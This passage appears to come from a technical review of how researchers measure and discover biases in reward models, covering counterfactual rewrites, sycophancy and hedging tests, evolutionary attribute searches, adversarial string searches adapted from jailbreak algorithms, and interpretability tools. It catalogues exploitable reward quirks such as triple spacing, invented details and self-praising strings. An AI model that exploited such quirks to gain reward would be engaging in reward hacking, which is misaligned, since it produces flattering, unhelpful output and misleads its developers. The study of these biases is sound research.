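Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored $-7.6$. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to $-5.6$. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at $-5.6$, so comparing the two rewrites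 gives an estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the simple comparison of averages and the comparison with originals both became less accurate as the share of misspelt words increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average needs two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. If polish is worth 0.5 when the rewriter adds the attribute but only 0.3 when it removes it, the estimate in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.2. This assumption seems likely to fail for an attribute such as length, because a model may add new facts when it lengthens an answer and drop useful ones when it shortens it. The second assumption is that the polish is worth the same with or without the attribute. Reber and colleagues say the method works under these conditions but do not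 claim that rewriters meet them, and they concede that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

They then applied RATE to several reward models that ranked highly at the time. They found that simple averages had greatly exaggerated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and had understated the effect of sentiment. Some of the well-known "length bias" may therefore come from the way researchers measured it. One of the models came from a project to correct biases, including length bias, in another reward model. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than the simple averages suggested, and it may have begun to penalize complex answers.

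Wang and colleagues also define bias strength by comparing two rewrites, but to save money their experiments used the original response as the version without the attribute. The comparison therefore again includes the polish that rewriting adds. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, used three rewriters from different companies, and checked that another model could name the attribute from the pairs. These precautions help against the quirks of one rewriter, but not against changes that all three tend to make.

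The shortcut can also make an effect look smaller than it is. One of their attributes was the use of long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. It appeared in 30% of the originals, and the rewriters produced it in only 77% of the rewrites. The two sides therefore differed by 48 percentage points rather than 100, so the measured bias strength is probably only about half the real one.

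### Results that depend on the prompts

A bias strength is an average over the audit distribution, so it can change with the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues measured seven formatting attributes, including bold type, lists and emojis, on Skywork-V2-8B. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts asking for a how-to guide to an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists. This preference is not necessarily an error, because numbered steps are often the best format for a how-to guide.

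Opposite preferences can also cancel. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of sentences that continued a short text, one with a stereotype and one that contradicted it. An earlier Skywork model chose the anti-stereotype in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral. But it chose the anti-stereotype in only 36% of the pairs about gender and 42% of those about professions, against 57% of those about race. (The figure for religion was 60%, but with only 78 pairs this could be chance.)

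Sometimes the apparent error comes from the wording of the test. In one test, a reward model with 70 billion parameters scored a morally acceptable action above an unacceptable one in 39% of pairs when the prompt was a fixed, generic question, and in 99.6% when the prompt gave an explicit instruction. Two reasonable tests of the same bias can also give different results. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, even though it showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns.

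### Five suspected errors in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of such measurements. The researchers tested Skywork-V2-8B, two other Skywork models built on Alibaba's Qwen models and trained by the same method, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small network. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so they don't need a judge to decide which response is better.

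The table gives their main results in percent, except for the hedging column, which is in percentage points. The last column is each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, verbose | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
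| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 | 79.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 26.4 |

Fein and colleagues tested whether the length of an answer affects its reward. For each school mathematics problem in their set, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer of about 477 words. If length didn't matter, both correct versions would score higher than the wrong answer equally often. DeBERTa shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct from wrong answers of similar length, but it scores the correct answer higher 84% of the time when that answer is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, against longer answers. Fein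 and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

A simple correlation would have been misleading here. All five models tend to give higher rewards to longer responses in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61, but the longer responses in that set may be better. The controlled test also has a weakness. The verbose answer is a rewrite by an 8-billion-parameter model, while the wrong answer is an original, so some of the drop may come from the rewriter's prose. Condensing the verbose answers again and scoring the results, as in RATE, would help to separate the effect of verbosity from the effect of rewriting.

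To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues added the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a fixed answer sentence. The test uses no rewriter, so there is no polish to correct for. They argue that a reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. On the mathematics problems, Skywork-V2-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one in 0.7% of cases, and a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5%. Across four datasets and all five models, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

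The penalty for hedging hardly depends on whether the reward model ranks the answers correctly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-V2-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked wrongly. This test used a single hedging phrase, so it can't show how the models score more natural expressions of doubt. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether the label with the highest score matched the reward model's accuracy. The best correlation was 0.35, for Skywork-V2-8B, and DeBERTa's was zero.

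To test whether answer order affects reward models, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D of multiple-choice questions. DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics varied between positions with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. For Skywork-V2-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 points on mathematics and 0.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the same options were listed in an ordinary sentence, Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy still differed between the first and last positions by 24 points on mathematics, but by less than 2 on MMLU. Testing it only on general knowledge would have made it look almost free of the error.

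In the sycophancy test, the user's message ends with "I think the answer is" and a suggestion. Fein and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the reward model ranks correctly without a suggestion, because deferring to the user can be reasonable when the model has no better information. Even so, each model sided with a wrong user in more than 23% of cases. Siding with a right user is desirable, so the table's two columns need to be read together. AllenAI-8B nearly always sides with a right user, but it also sides with a wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa sides with right and wrong users about equally often, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right.

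Fein and colleagues suspected that reward models favour text that sounds like particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with the median of nine others. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

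This is the weakest of the five results because it uses no counterfactual pairs. Responses that sound like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better than responses that sound like the older Llama 2 models in the comparison. Familiarity with the base model doesn't fully explain the result, since Skywork-V2-8B, which is built on Llama 3.1, had a higher correlation with this Qwen model (0.25) than with Llama 3.1 (0.19).

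### What accuracy benchmarks leave out

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. RewardBench 2 pairs each prompt with a preferred response and one or more rejected ones, and a reward model scores a point when it ranks the preferred response highest. These scores are useful, and DeBERTa's 26.4% is a good reason not to use it as a reward model in training. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on tests of safety and moral judgement across 24 models, but at only 0.48 among dedicated reward models.

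A high benchmark score is much weaker evidence about specific errors. Skywork-V2-8B has the best RewardBench 2 score in the table and the second-largest penalty for hedging. AllenAI-8B scores 10 points higher than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on the benchmark but more often favors answers that agree with users who are wrong. When Fein and colleagues edited the internal states of Skywork-V2-8B to remove the hedging penalty, the penalty fell from 27.1 to 0.8 points. The RewardBench 2 score barely changed, from 89.4 to 89.3, so the benchmark could not have detected this error.

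A reward model's accuracy can fail to reveal an error that strongly affects the trained policy, partly because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses is 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, so an unwanted bonus of half a point would rarely change which response scores higher. But by the formula for the trained policy, at $\beta = 0.1$ the same half point multiplies the odds of the behaviour that earns it by about 148.

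An error in a reward model can raise its benchmark score. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text datasets, searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate preferred from rejected responses. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared. Markdown headers helped predict the label in the factual questions, as did length and formatting in the questions about staying on topic. A reward model that gave credit for apologising would therefore score higher on the safety questions than its judgement of safety deserved.

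Breaking down a benchmark score can show that something is wrong with a reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results on RM-Bench, which reports accuracy at three levels of difficulty. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 67.6%, but its accuracy falls from 88.9% on the easy level to 42.1% on the hard one. Choosing at random would give 50%, so some feature of the hard pairs must be leading the model to score the wrong response higher. The accuracy figure does not identify that feature, and a counterfactual test can confirm it only after someone has suggested it.

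## Searching for errors nobody has named

Every test in the previous section looked for an error that researchers already suspected. They checked reward models for a bias towards length or agreement because earlier work had reported one, but nobody had a reason to check whether extra spaces between words raise the score. Finding an error like that requires a method for generating hypotheses as well as testing them.

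Wang and colleagues built such a procedure, which works like an evolutionary algorithm. Language models generate candidate attributes, each candidate goes through the counterfactual test, and those that do best become the starting point for new candidates.

### Proposing candidates

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, ranging from Python debugging and workplace emails to conspiracy theories and the meaning of dreams. For each topic, one language model invented concrete situations and another wrote several prompts for each situation. They kept the topics narrow because a preference can be specific to one kind of request, as with lists in how-to guides. Because the prompts are synthetic, they may not resemble what real users ask.

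Six open language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model was then given several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed features that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores first, so the answers with the highest rewards looked like the worst and the language model searched them for faults. They didn't mention reward model biases in the instructions, because the language model might then have repeated biases described in its training data. After merging proposals that meant the same thing, they had 64 candidate features for each topic.

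### Selecting and varying them

GPT-5-mini rewrites answers to add each candidate attribute. The search measures the bias strength (the average change in reward) and how often the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute. A good candidate scores high on the first measure and low on the second. Few candidates are best on both, so the search keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.

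Suppose attribute A raises the reward by 1.0 and the judge prefers it 40% of the time. For attribute B the figures are 0.5 and 10%, and for attribute C they are 0.4 and 30%. C is off the frontier because B raises the reward more and the judge prefers B less often. A and B both stay on it because A raises the reward more than B does, but the judge prefers B less often.

This selection keeps sixteen candidates. A language model writes four variations of each, and the search tests the originals and variations together on a fresh batch of prompts. After four rounds of variation, the search has tried $64 + 4 \times 64 = 320$ candidates, and the best ten go on to validation.

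Validation uses prompts that the search has not seen and adds two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A candidate passes if it raises the reward and the judge disfavors it, with both results statistically significant after a correction for the number of candidates tested. Without that correction, some candidates would pass by chance. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and attributes that people would not find undesirable. For Skywork-V2-8B, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained.

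### Ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues tested the 17 candidates again on a third set of prompts, with a stricter significance threshold of 1%. This time an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest value across the three rewriters.

| Topic of the prompts | Attribute added to the answer | Change in reward | Judge prefers it (%) |
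|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Short quotation from a named official | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8 to 18 |
| The model's consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26 to 39 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim that the model learns continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11 to 12 |
| Political opinions | Opening that declares the answer objective | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36 to 41 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2 |
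| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9 to 36 |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17 to 26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11 to 55 |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12 to 33 |
| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21 to 57 |

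Eight of the ten attributes are well supported as biases. The other two, encouragement to gather evidence and a list of mistakes that get people caught, are less well supported. A bias requires the reward model and the judge to disagree, but the test checks them separately. With Claude Haiku's rewrites, both attributes raised the reward, but the judge also preferred them slightly more than half the time. With Grok's rewrites, the judge disliked them, but the reward hardly changed. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites clearly showed the reward model and the judge disagreeing.

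GPT-5-mini's rewrites also gave the largest change in reward for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The most extreme case is an attribute that failed, the use of long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. It raised the reward by 6.37 with GPT-5-mini but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku and 0.99 with Grok. GPT-5-mini may make bolder edits, but it was also the only rewriter used during the search, so the search could have selected attributes that go with some quirk of its prose. The final test adds other rewriters to catch such attributes, and they caught the TikTok one.

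Another of the seven failures may be a real error. Ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, while the judge was exactly indifferent. The search counts an attribute as a bias only if the judge dislikes it, so this one failed. By the formula for the trained policy, at $\beta = 0.1$ a bonus of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 8,100. Developers would want to know if a policy ended nearly every answer with the same phrase, even a harmless one. A search for attributes that the judge considers irrelevant would need a different rule, such as a large change in reward and a judge's preference close to 50%.

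Some of the ten may also share a cause. In most of the sample pairs that Wang and colleagues print for three of them (the quotation, the advice about distress, and the mistakes that get people caught), the original answer is a refusal or a statement that the model cannot verify something, often only one line long. The rewrite adds a sentence. Skywork-V2-8B may therefore score any answer higher if it says more than "I can't help with that", whatever the extra sentence contains. Adding an irrelevant but harmless sentence to the same refusals would test this.

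### How the search reached triple spaces

Wang and colleagues traced the triple-space attribute back through the search. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, and the language model proposed spelling errors as a candidate.

| Generation | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0 |
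| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3 |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. A search that discarded every candidate with a negative effect would have dropped them immediately. Wang and colleagues' search discards at most 40% of candidates for low reward, and its Pareto selection favours attributes that the judge strongly dislikes, even if they do poorly on reward. The spelling errors and doubled words therefore stayed in the search long enough for a variation on them to produce the attribute about spacing.

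For prompts about political opinions, the search found the attribute "triple spaces between words". Wang and colleagues then measured its effect on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements for each. The average change in reward was positive on 13 topics and negative on 7. The largest increase was 2.37, on conspiracy theories. Triple spacing lowered the reward by 3.68 on workplace emails and by 2.34 on short explanations of scientific concepts. The bias mostly appears in conversational exchanges, but Wang and colleagues did not find a rule that fits every topic. A developer who knew only the result for political opinions would mispredict the effect on some other topics.

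The same measurements show that the search can miss large biases. Triple spacing raised the reward by 1.30 on moral dilemmas and 1.09 on medical questions, but the search had returned no biases for either topic. It also missed triple spacing on conspiracy theories and on the model's consciousness, where the effect was larger than on politics. Presumably, no sampled answer in those topics contained the typo that first led the search to triple spacing. The lack of results for 13 topics therefore doesn't mean that the reward model has no errors there. Wang and colleagues accept that they have not found all of the model's biases, but based on their tests with injected biases, they think the search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive ones.

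### From a quotation to invented details

The quotation from an official was probably a special case of the bias towards invented details. The effect of the broader bias is 2.52, about twice that of the quotation. Wang and colleagues wrote the broader attribute by hand before looking at the test results. They told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refused or complied, so that the comparison would not mix invention with helpfulness.

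They speculate that reward models with this bias may be one reason training makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. They did not test this, since they trained no policy on the reward. In the experiment, a person had to recognise the general rule, because the search works by local variation and its variations on the quotation had not reached that rule.

### Whether repeated variation helps

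An evolutionary search is more complicated than asking for many candidates at once and keeping the best, so Wang and colleagues compared the two. They ran the search with five rounds of testing, with three rounds, and with a single round, always with 320 candidates. To score a run, they added up the bias strengths of the attributes it found and reduced the credit for attributes that resembled earlier ones:

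$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\left(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\right).$$

Here the attributes are in order of decreasing bias strength, and $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ is the similarity between the descriptions of two attributes under a text embedding model. If a run finds two attributes with bias strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and their descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, it scores $1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 1.08$, only slightly more than the 1.0 it would score for the stronger attribute alone.

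The search with five rounds did best and the search with one round did worst. But Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of cost, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed. They acknowledge that the order could change if the runs were repeated, since a language model's proposals vary from run to run.

Some of the longer searches' advantage may come from repeated measurement rather than from variation. Those searches test surviving candidates on new prompts in every round, so a candidate that did well by luck has several chances to fail before validation. The single-round search measures each candidate on one batch of 32 prompts and sends the top ten straight to validation. A single-round search that retested its best candidates would separate the two effects. The ancestry of triple spaces is better evidence for variation, since no sampled answer contained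 triple spaces and the search still reached them.

The method looks for attributes that one model favours and another does not, so it applies to any two models that can express a preference. Researchers could use it on a language model that acts as the judge in training, by comparing that model, in place of the reward model, with a more trusted judge. Both models would then give only choices, not scores. So far Wang and colleagues have applied the method only to reward models from the Skywork-V2 family, because calls to the judge are expensive.

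### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A search that starts from sampled answers depends on what the sampled models happen to write. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by scoring every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, computer code, emojis and text in many languages. The researchers tested ten open reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in January 2025, and sorted the tokens by score.

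The highest-scoring tokens were mostly predictable, such as "love", "freedom" and "wonder". A small model built on Gemma also gave a high score to "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. That model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly words for violence and cruelty, along with slurs, but they also included "blacks". In a Llama model from the same developer, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, below "jihadists".

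Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. That is plausible, and similar errors have appeared in software that detects hate speech. They cannot confirm this explanation because the training data is poorly documented.

A low score for "homosexuals" does not by itself prove an error, since the word is a strange answer to the question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they rank higher. People ranked "Black people" around 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. People ranked "Universe" first, and the models' average rank for it was 320th.

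The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between a reward model and the website averaged 0.29, which means they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. Moderate disagreement with the website is expected, because its users are not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a different question. But those differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 6,000 places for one group of people.

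Scoring a whole vocabulary also lets researchers test for general patterns. Many tokens scored badly whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the "worst thing ever", and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the two rankings were not simple opposites. Christian and colleagues also found that more common words tended to score higher, in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". After they allowed for how positive each word is, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". The evidence for a general bias towards common words is therefore weaker than it first appears. Such a bias would matter because the penalty for drifting from the starting model already favours common words, and the reward would favour them further.

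This method covers every single-token answer to a given prompt, but those answers are a tiny and unusual set of responses. Annotators compared whole answers, so a lone token is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and a policy rarely writes one. Errors such as padding or invented details cannot appear in a single token. The method is better suited to comparing reward models with each other, and Christian and colleagues used it again in their later work on what reward models inherit from their base models.

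### Searching for strings that score too well

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion possible two-token answers, too many to score. Christian and colleagues therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding strings that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. It starts with an arbitrary string, uses the gradient of the score to estimate which token swaps would raise it, tries some of them, keeps an improvement and repeats. This search requires access to the network's weights, whereas Wang and colleagues' method requires only the scores.

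For the "greatest thing" question, the small Gemma model scored the single token "LOVE" at 4.6. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, made of two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop. Two asterisks start bold type in Markdown, and they appear in several of the best strings. In a longer search on the "worst thing ever", one high-scoring answer ended with "This famous response WINS!"

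These strings show that the reward model gives high scores to answers no one would want, but not why it does so. The longer string contains asterisks, capital letters, self-praise and a remark that the question has no measurable answer, and any of these could explain the score. To find the cause, a researcher has to guess the rule and test it with counterfactual pairs, for example by scoring "LIFE." with and without the asterisks.

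Bukharin and colleagues, and Pathmanathan and Huang, developed other adversarial searches for reward models in 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that such searches find specific failures that are hard to turn into general descriptions. This may not matter to a developer who only wants more training data, because a reward model can learn from a failing example without anyone knowing the rule behind it. It matters more to someone deciding whether a reward model is safe to use, because a thousand failing strings could come from one error or from a hundred. Gradient searches also tend to return text so odd that a policy might never produce it, and they can miss a mild error in fluent text because stranger strings score higher.

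### Training a model to explain preferences

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why the reward model scored one of two ordinary answers above the other. This model first learns from explanations that GPT-4o wrote. It then proposes several explanations for each pair, such as "restates the user's situation", and the reward model's scores are used to judge which are good.

Each explanation has to pass two tests. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Further training then makes the explainer more likely to give explanations that passed both tests and less likely to give the others.

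Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour gives some protection against the polish that rewriters add by accident. If polish raises the score by 0.5 and the behaviour has no effect, both rewrites gain 0.5, so the explanation passes the first test and fails the second. But if polish raises the score by more than the behaviour does, removing the behaviour still raises the score, and the second test rejects a correct explanation. The tests are therefore likely to miss small but real effects.

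On 300 new pairs scored by FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, 48% of the explanations from the best version of the explainer passed both tests. GPT-4o's own explanations passed 36% of the time, and those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 21% of the time. On two other reward models, the best version's explanations passed 41% and 45% of the time. Training with feedback clearly helps, but 48% is a modest success rate, because a quarter of explanations would pass if each rewrite moved the score up or down at random. More than half of the system's explanations fail at least one test, so a researcher who uses one should rerun both tests on it.

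To look for biases, *RewardExplainer* generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, discarded those that failed the counterfactual tests and combined the rest. Six potential biases remained:

- padding that adds no substance
- formal or technical wording that makes an answer sound expert
- restating the user's situation
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- more forceful wording
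- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated

The paper illustrates them with a question about a model whose expected accuracy is around 70%. The answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and the version with precise uncertainty adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that has no basis in the question.

These descriptions are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and a developer can edit a response to match them. It is less clear how general they are. When the explainer summarised RM-Mistral-7B's preferences over a larger set of pairs, one result was a preference for plain answers with little commentary or embellishment, which is nearly the opposite of padding. Both preferences could hold for different kinds of prompt, but then each description leaves out when it applies, as "triple spaces between words" did.

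*RewardExplainer* proposes attributes without choosing from a list, but its training limits which ones it is likely to propose. Its training examples included two datasets built around known kinds of reward hacking, GPT-4o wrote the first explanations, and GPT-5.5 helped decide which mechanisms counted as biases. All six results resemble errors researchers already knew about, described more precisely, and none is as unexpected as triple spacing. An explainer trained on sensible-sounding explanations may seldom suggest an attribute that makes no sense as a reason to prefer an answer, even when that attribute is the real reason.

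## Looking inside the reward model

*RewardExplainer* can confirm only explanations that a language model has proposed. The other searches have a similar limit, because they propose or change text and record the score. When a reward model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation between the text and the score. They might find that the model rewards a feature nobody had thought of, and they can investigate where in the network an error arises, which is impossible with behavioural tests alone.

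Most of the tools for this work come from research on text generators, whose last layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. One tool, the logit lens, multiplies the internal state partway through the network by this matrix, as if the network ended there. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it can show at which layer "Paris" becomes the most probable next token. A reward model has the list of weights $w_r$ in place of the matrix, so Nadaf's library, reward-lens, adapts the tools to use $w_r$ instead. This list defines a direction in the space of internal states, called the reward direction, and a final state further along it gets a higher score.

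### Splitting the score between layers

A language model keeps a running state for each token of the text. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's state separately. Both add their output to the running state, so the final state at the last token is a sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right).$$

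Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the state before the first layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer $\ell$. The reward is $w_r^\top h_{\text{final}} + b_r$, and multiplying a sum by $w_r$ is the same as multiplying each term and then adding:

$$r = b_r + \sum_{k=0}^{2L} w_r^\top u_k,$$

where $u_0$ is $h_{\text{embed}}$ and $u_1$ to $u_{2L}$ are the outputs of the attention parts and MLPs. Each term in the sum is one part's contribution to the reward. Suppose the state has only two numbers, the reward direction is $(2, -1)$, $b_r$ is zero, and three parts add $(0.1, 0)$, $(0.3, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, -0.4)$. Their contributions are $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, then $2 \times 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.4$, and $2 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4$. The final state is $(0.9, -0.2)$ and the reward is 2.0, of which the last part contributes 70%.

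Calculating these contributions is called attribution. It is correlational because it describes one run of the network, not what would happen if a part were different. A part that adds $(0.2, 0.4)$ contributes zero, since $2 \times 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$, but what a later layer adds might depend on that output. Removing the part could then change the reward a great deal.

Real networks also rescale the final state to a standard size before multiplying it by $w_r$. Nadaf treats this step as part of $w_r$, but the amount of rescaling depends on the response. In the example, dividing the state by its root-mean-square size of 0.65 gives a reward of 3.07. If the last part doubled its output, its contribution before rescaling would rise from 1.4 to 2.8, but the state would also be larger, so the reward would rise only to 3.16. The contributions add up to the reward for one response, but they poorly predict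 how the reward would change if one of them changed.

### When the preference appears

The layer-by-layer readout, which Nadaf calls the Reward Lens, multiplies the running state after each layer by $w_r$. In the example, it gives 0.2, then 0.6, then 2.0. For a pair of responses, Nadaf records the depth in the network at which the gap between their readouts first reaches half its final size.

He ran this on two 32-layer reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork v0.2, which is older than Skywork-V2-8B. The pairs came from RewardBench, 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. On Skywork v0.2, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the model for all four categories. On ArmoRM, that point averaged between 64% and 78%, depending on the category, and varied much more from pair to pair.

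Nadaf interprets the Skywork result as consistent with a single preference mechanism assembled near the output. But the readout detects only what lies along the reward direction. It would look the same if the network computed by the middle layers that an answer was wrong, stored this in another direction, and moved it onto the reward direction at the end. For text generators, researchers reduce this problem with the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer.

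In the attribution results, the last layer's MLP was also among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. This is partly expected, because no layer follows the last one. Its output can affect the score only by lying along the reward direction, whereas earlier layers also produce information for later ones.

On Skywork, the ten largest contributors were nearly the same across categories of pairs, which doesn't much help a researcher locate a particular error. They differed more on ArmoRM, which fits its design, since ArmoRM calculates 19 separate scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf uses the plain average of the 19 directions as the reward direction, so the contributions he calculates for ArmoRM add up to an average score, not the reward the model returns.

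### Swapping outputs between two responses

Activation patching changes the network's computation and measures the effect, so it gives causal evidence. In Nadaf's version, the researcher runs the network on a preferred and a rejected response and stores every part's output. The researcher then reruns the preferred response with one part's output replaced by the stored output from the rejected response. If the reward falls a lot, the score depended on that part's original output. The library can also replace an output with zeros, or copy a part's output from the preferred response into the run on the rejected one to test whether that part is enough to raise the score.

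Nadaf compared the two methods on the first pair in each of three categories. For each pair, he ranked all 64 parts (32 attention parts and 32 MLPs) by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
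| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf's main finding is that attribution does not predict the effect of patching. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs of the last three layers had the largest attributions (5.60 for the last layer) but almost no patching effect. The first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect (30.31), followed by the second layer's (11.53).

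Nadaf acknowledges that each figure in the table describes only one pair of responses, but argues that the conclusion is robust because it holds in all six cases. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair, so repeating the test on 200 pairs would take about 100 hours on one graphics processor. Many laboratories could afford this, and it would show how much the correlation varies between pairs. It would not settle why the two methods disagree, because the disagreement may come from how the outputs were swapped.

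### What the disagreement means

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other parts of the network compensate for the loss of a late MLP but nothing can compensate for the loss of an early layer. This may be true of many late parts, but it cannot be true of the MLP in the last layer, because no part comes after it to compensate. If its output at the last token changes, the final state changes by exactly the same amount. Apart from the rescaling step, patching it there should therefore change the reward by exactly the difference between what its original and patched outputs contribute.

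The near-zero effect more likely comes from how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the library replaces the outputs at the first 80 positions and leaves the last token's output unchanged. The reward depends only on the final state of the last token, and no information moves between tokens after the attention part of the last layer, so patching the last MLP at those 80 positions cannot affect the reward. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the preferred response receives an output from partway through the rejected one. Nadaf does not give the response lengths for the three pairs, but a longer preferred response would explain a near-zero effect in the last MLP.

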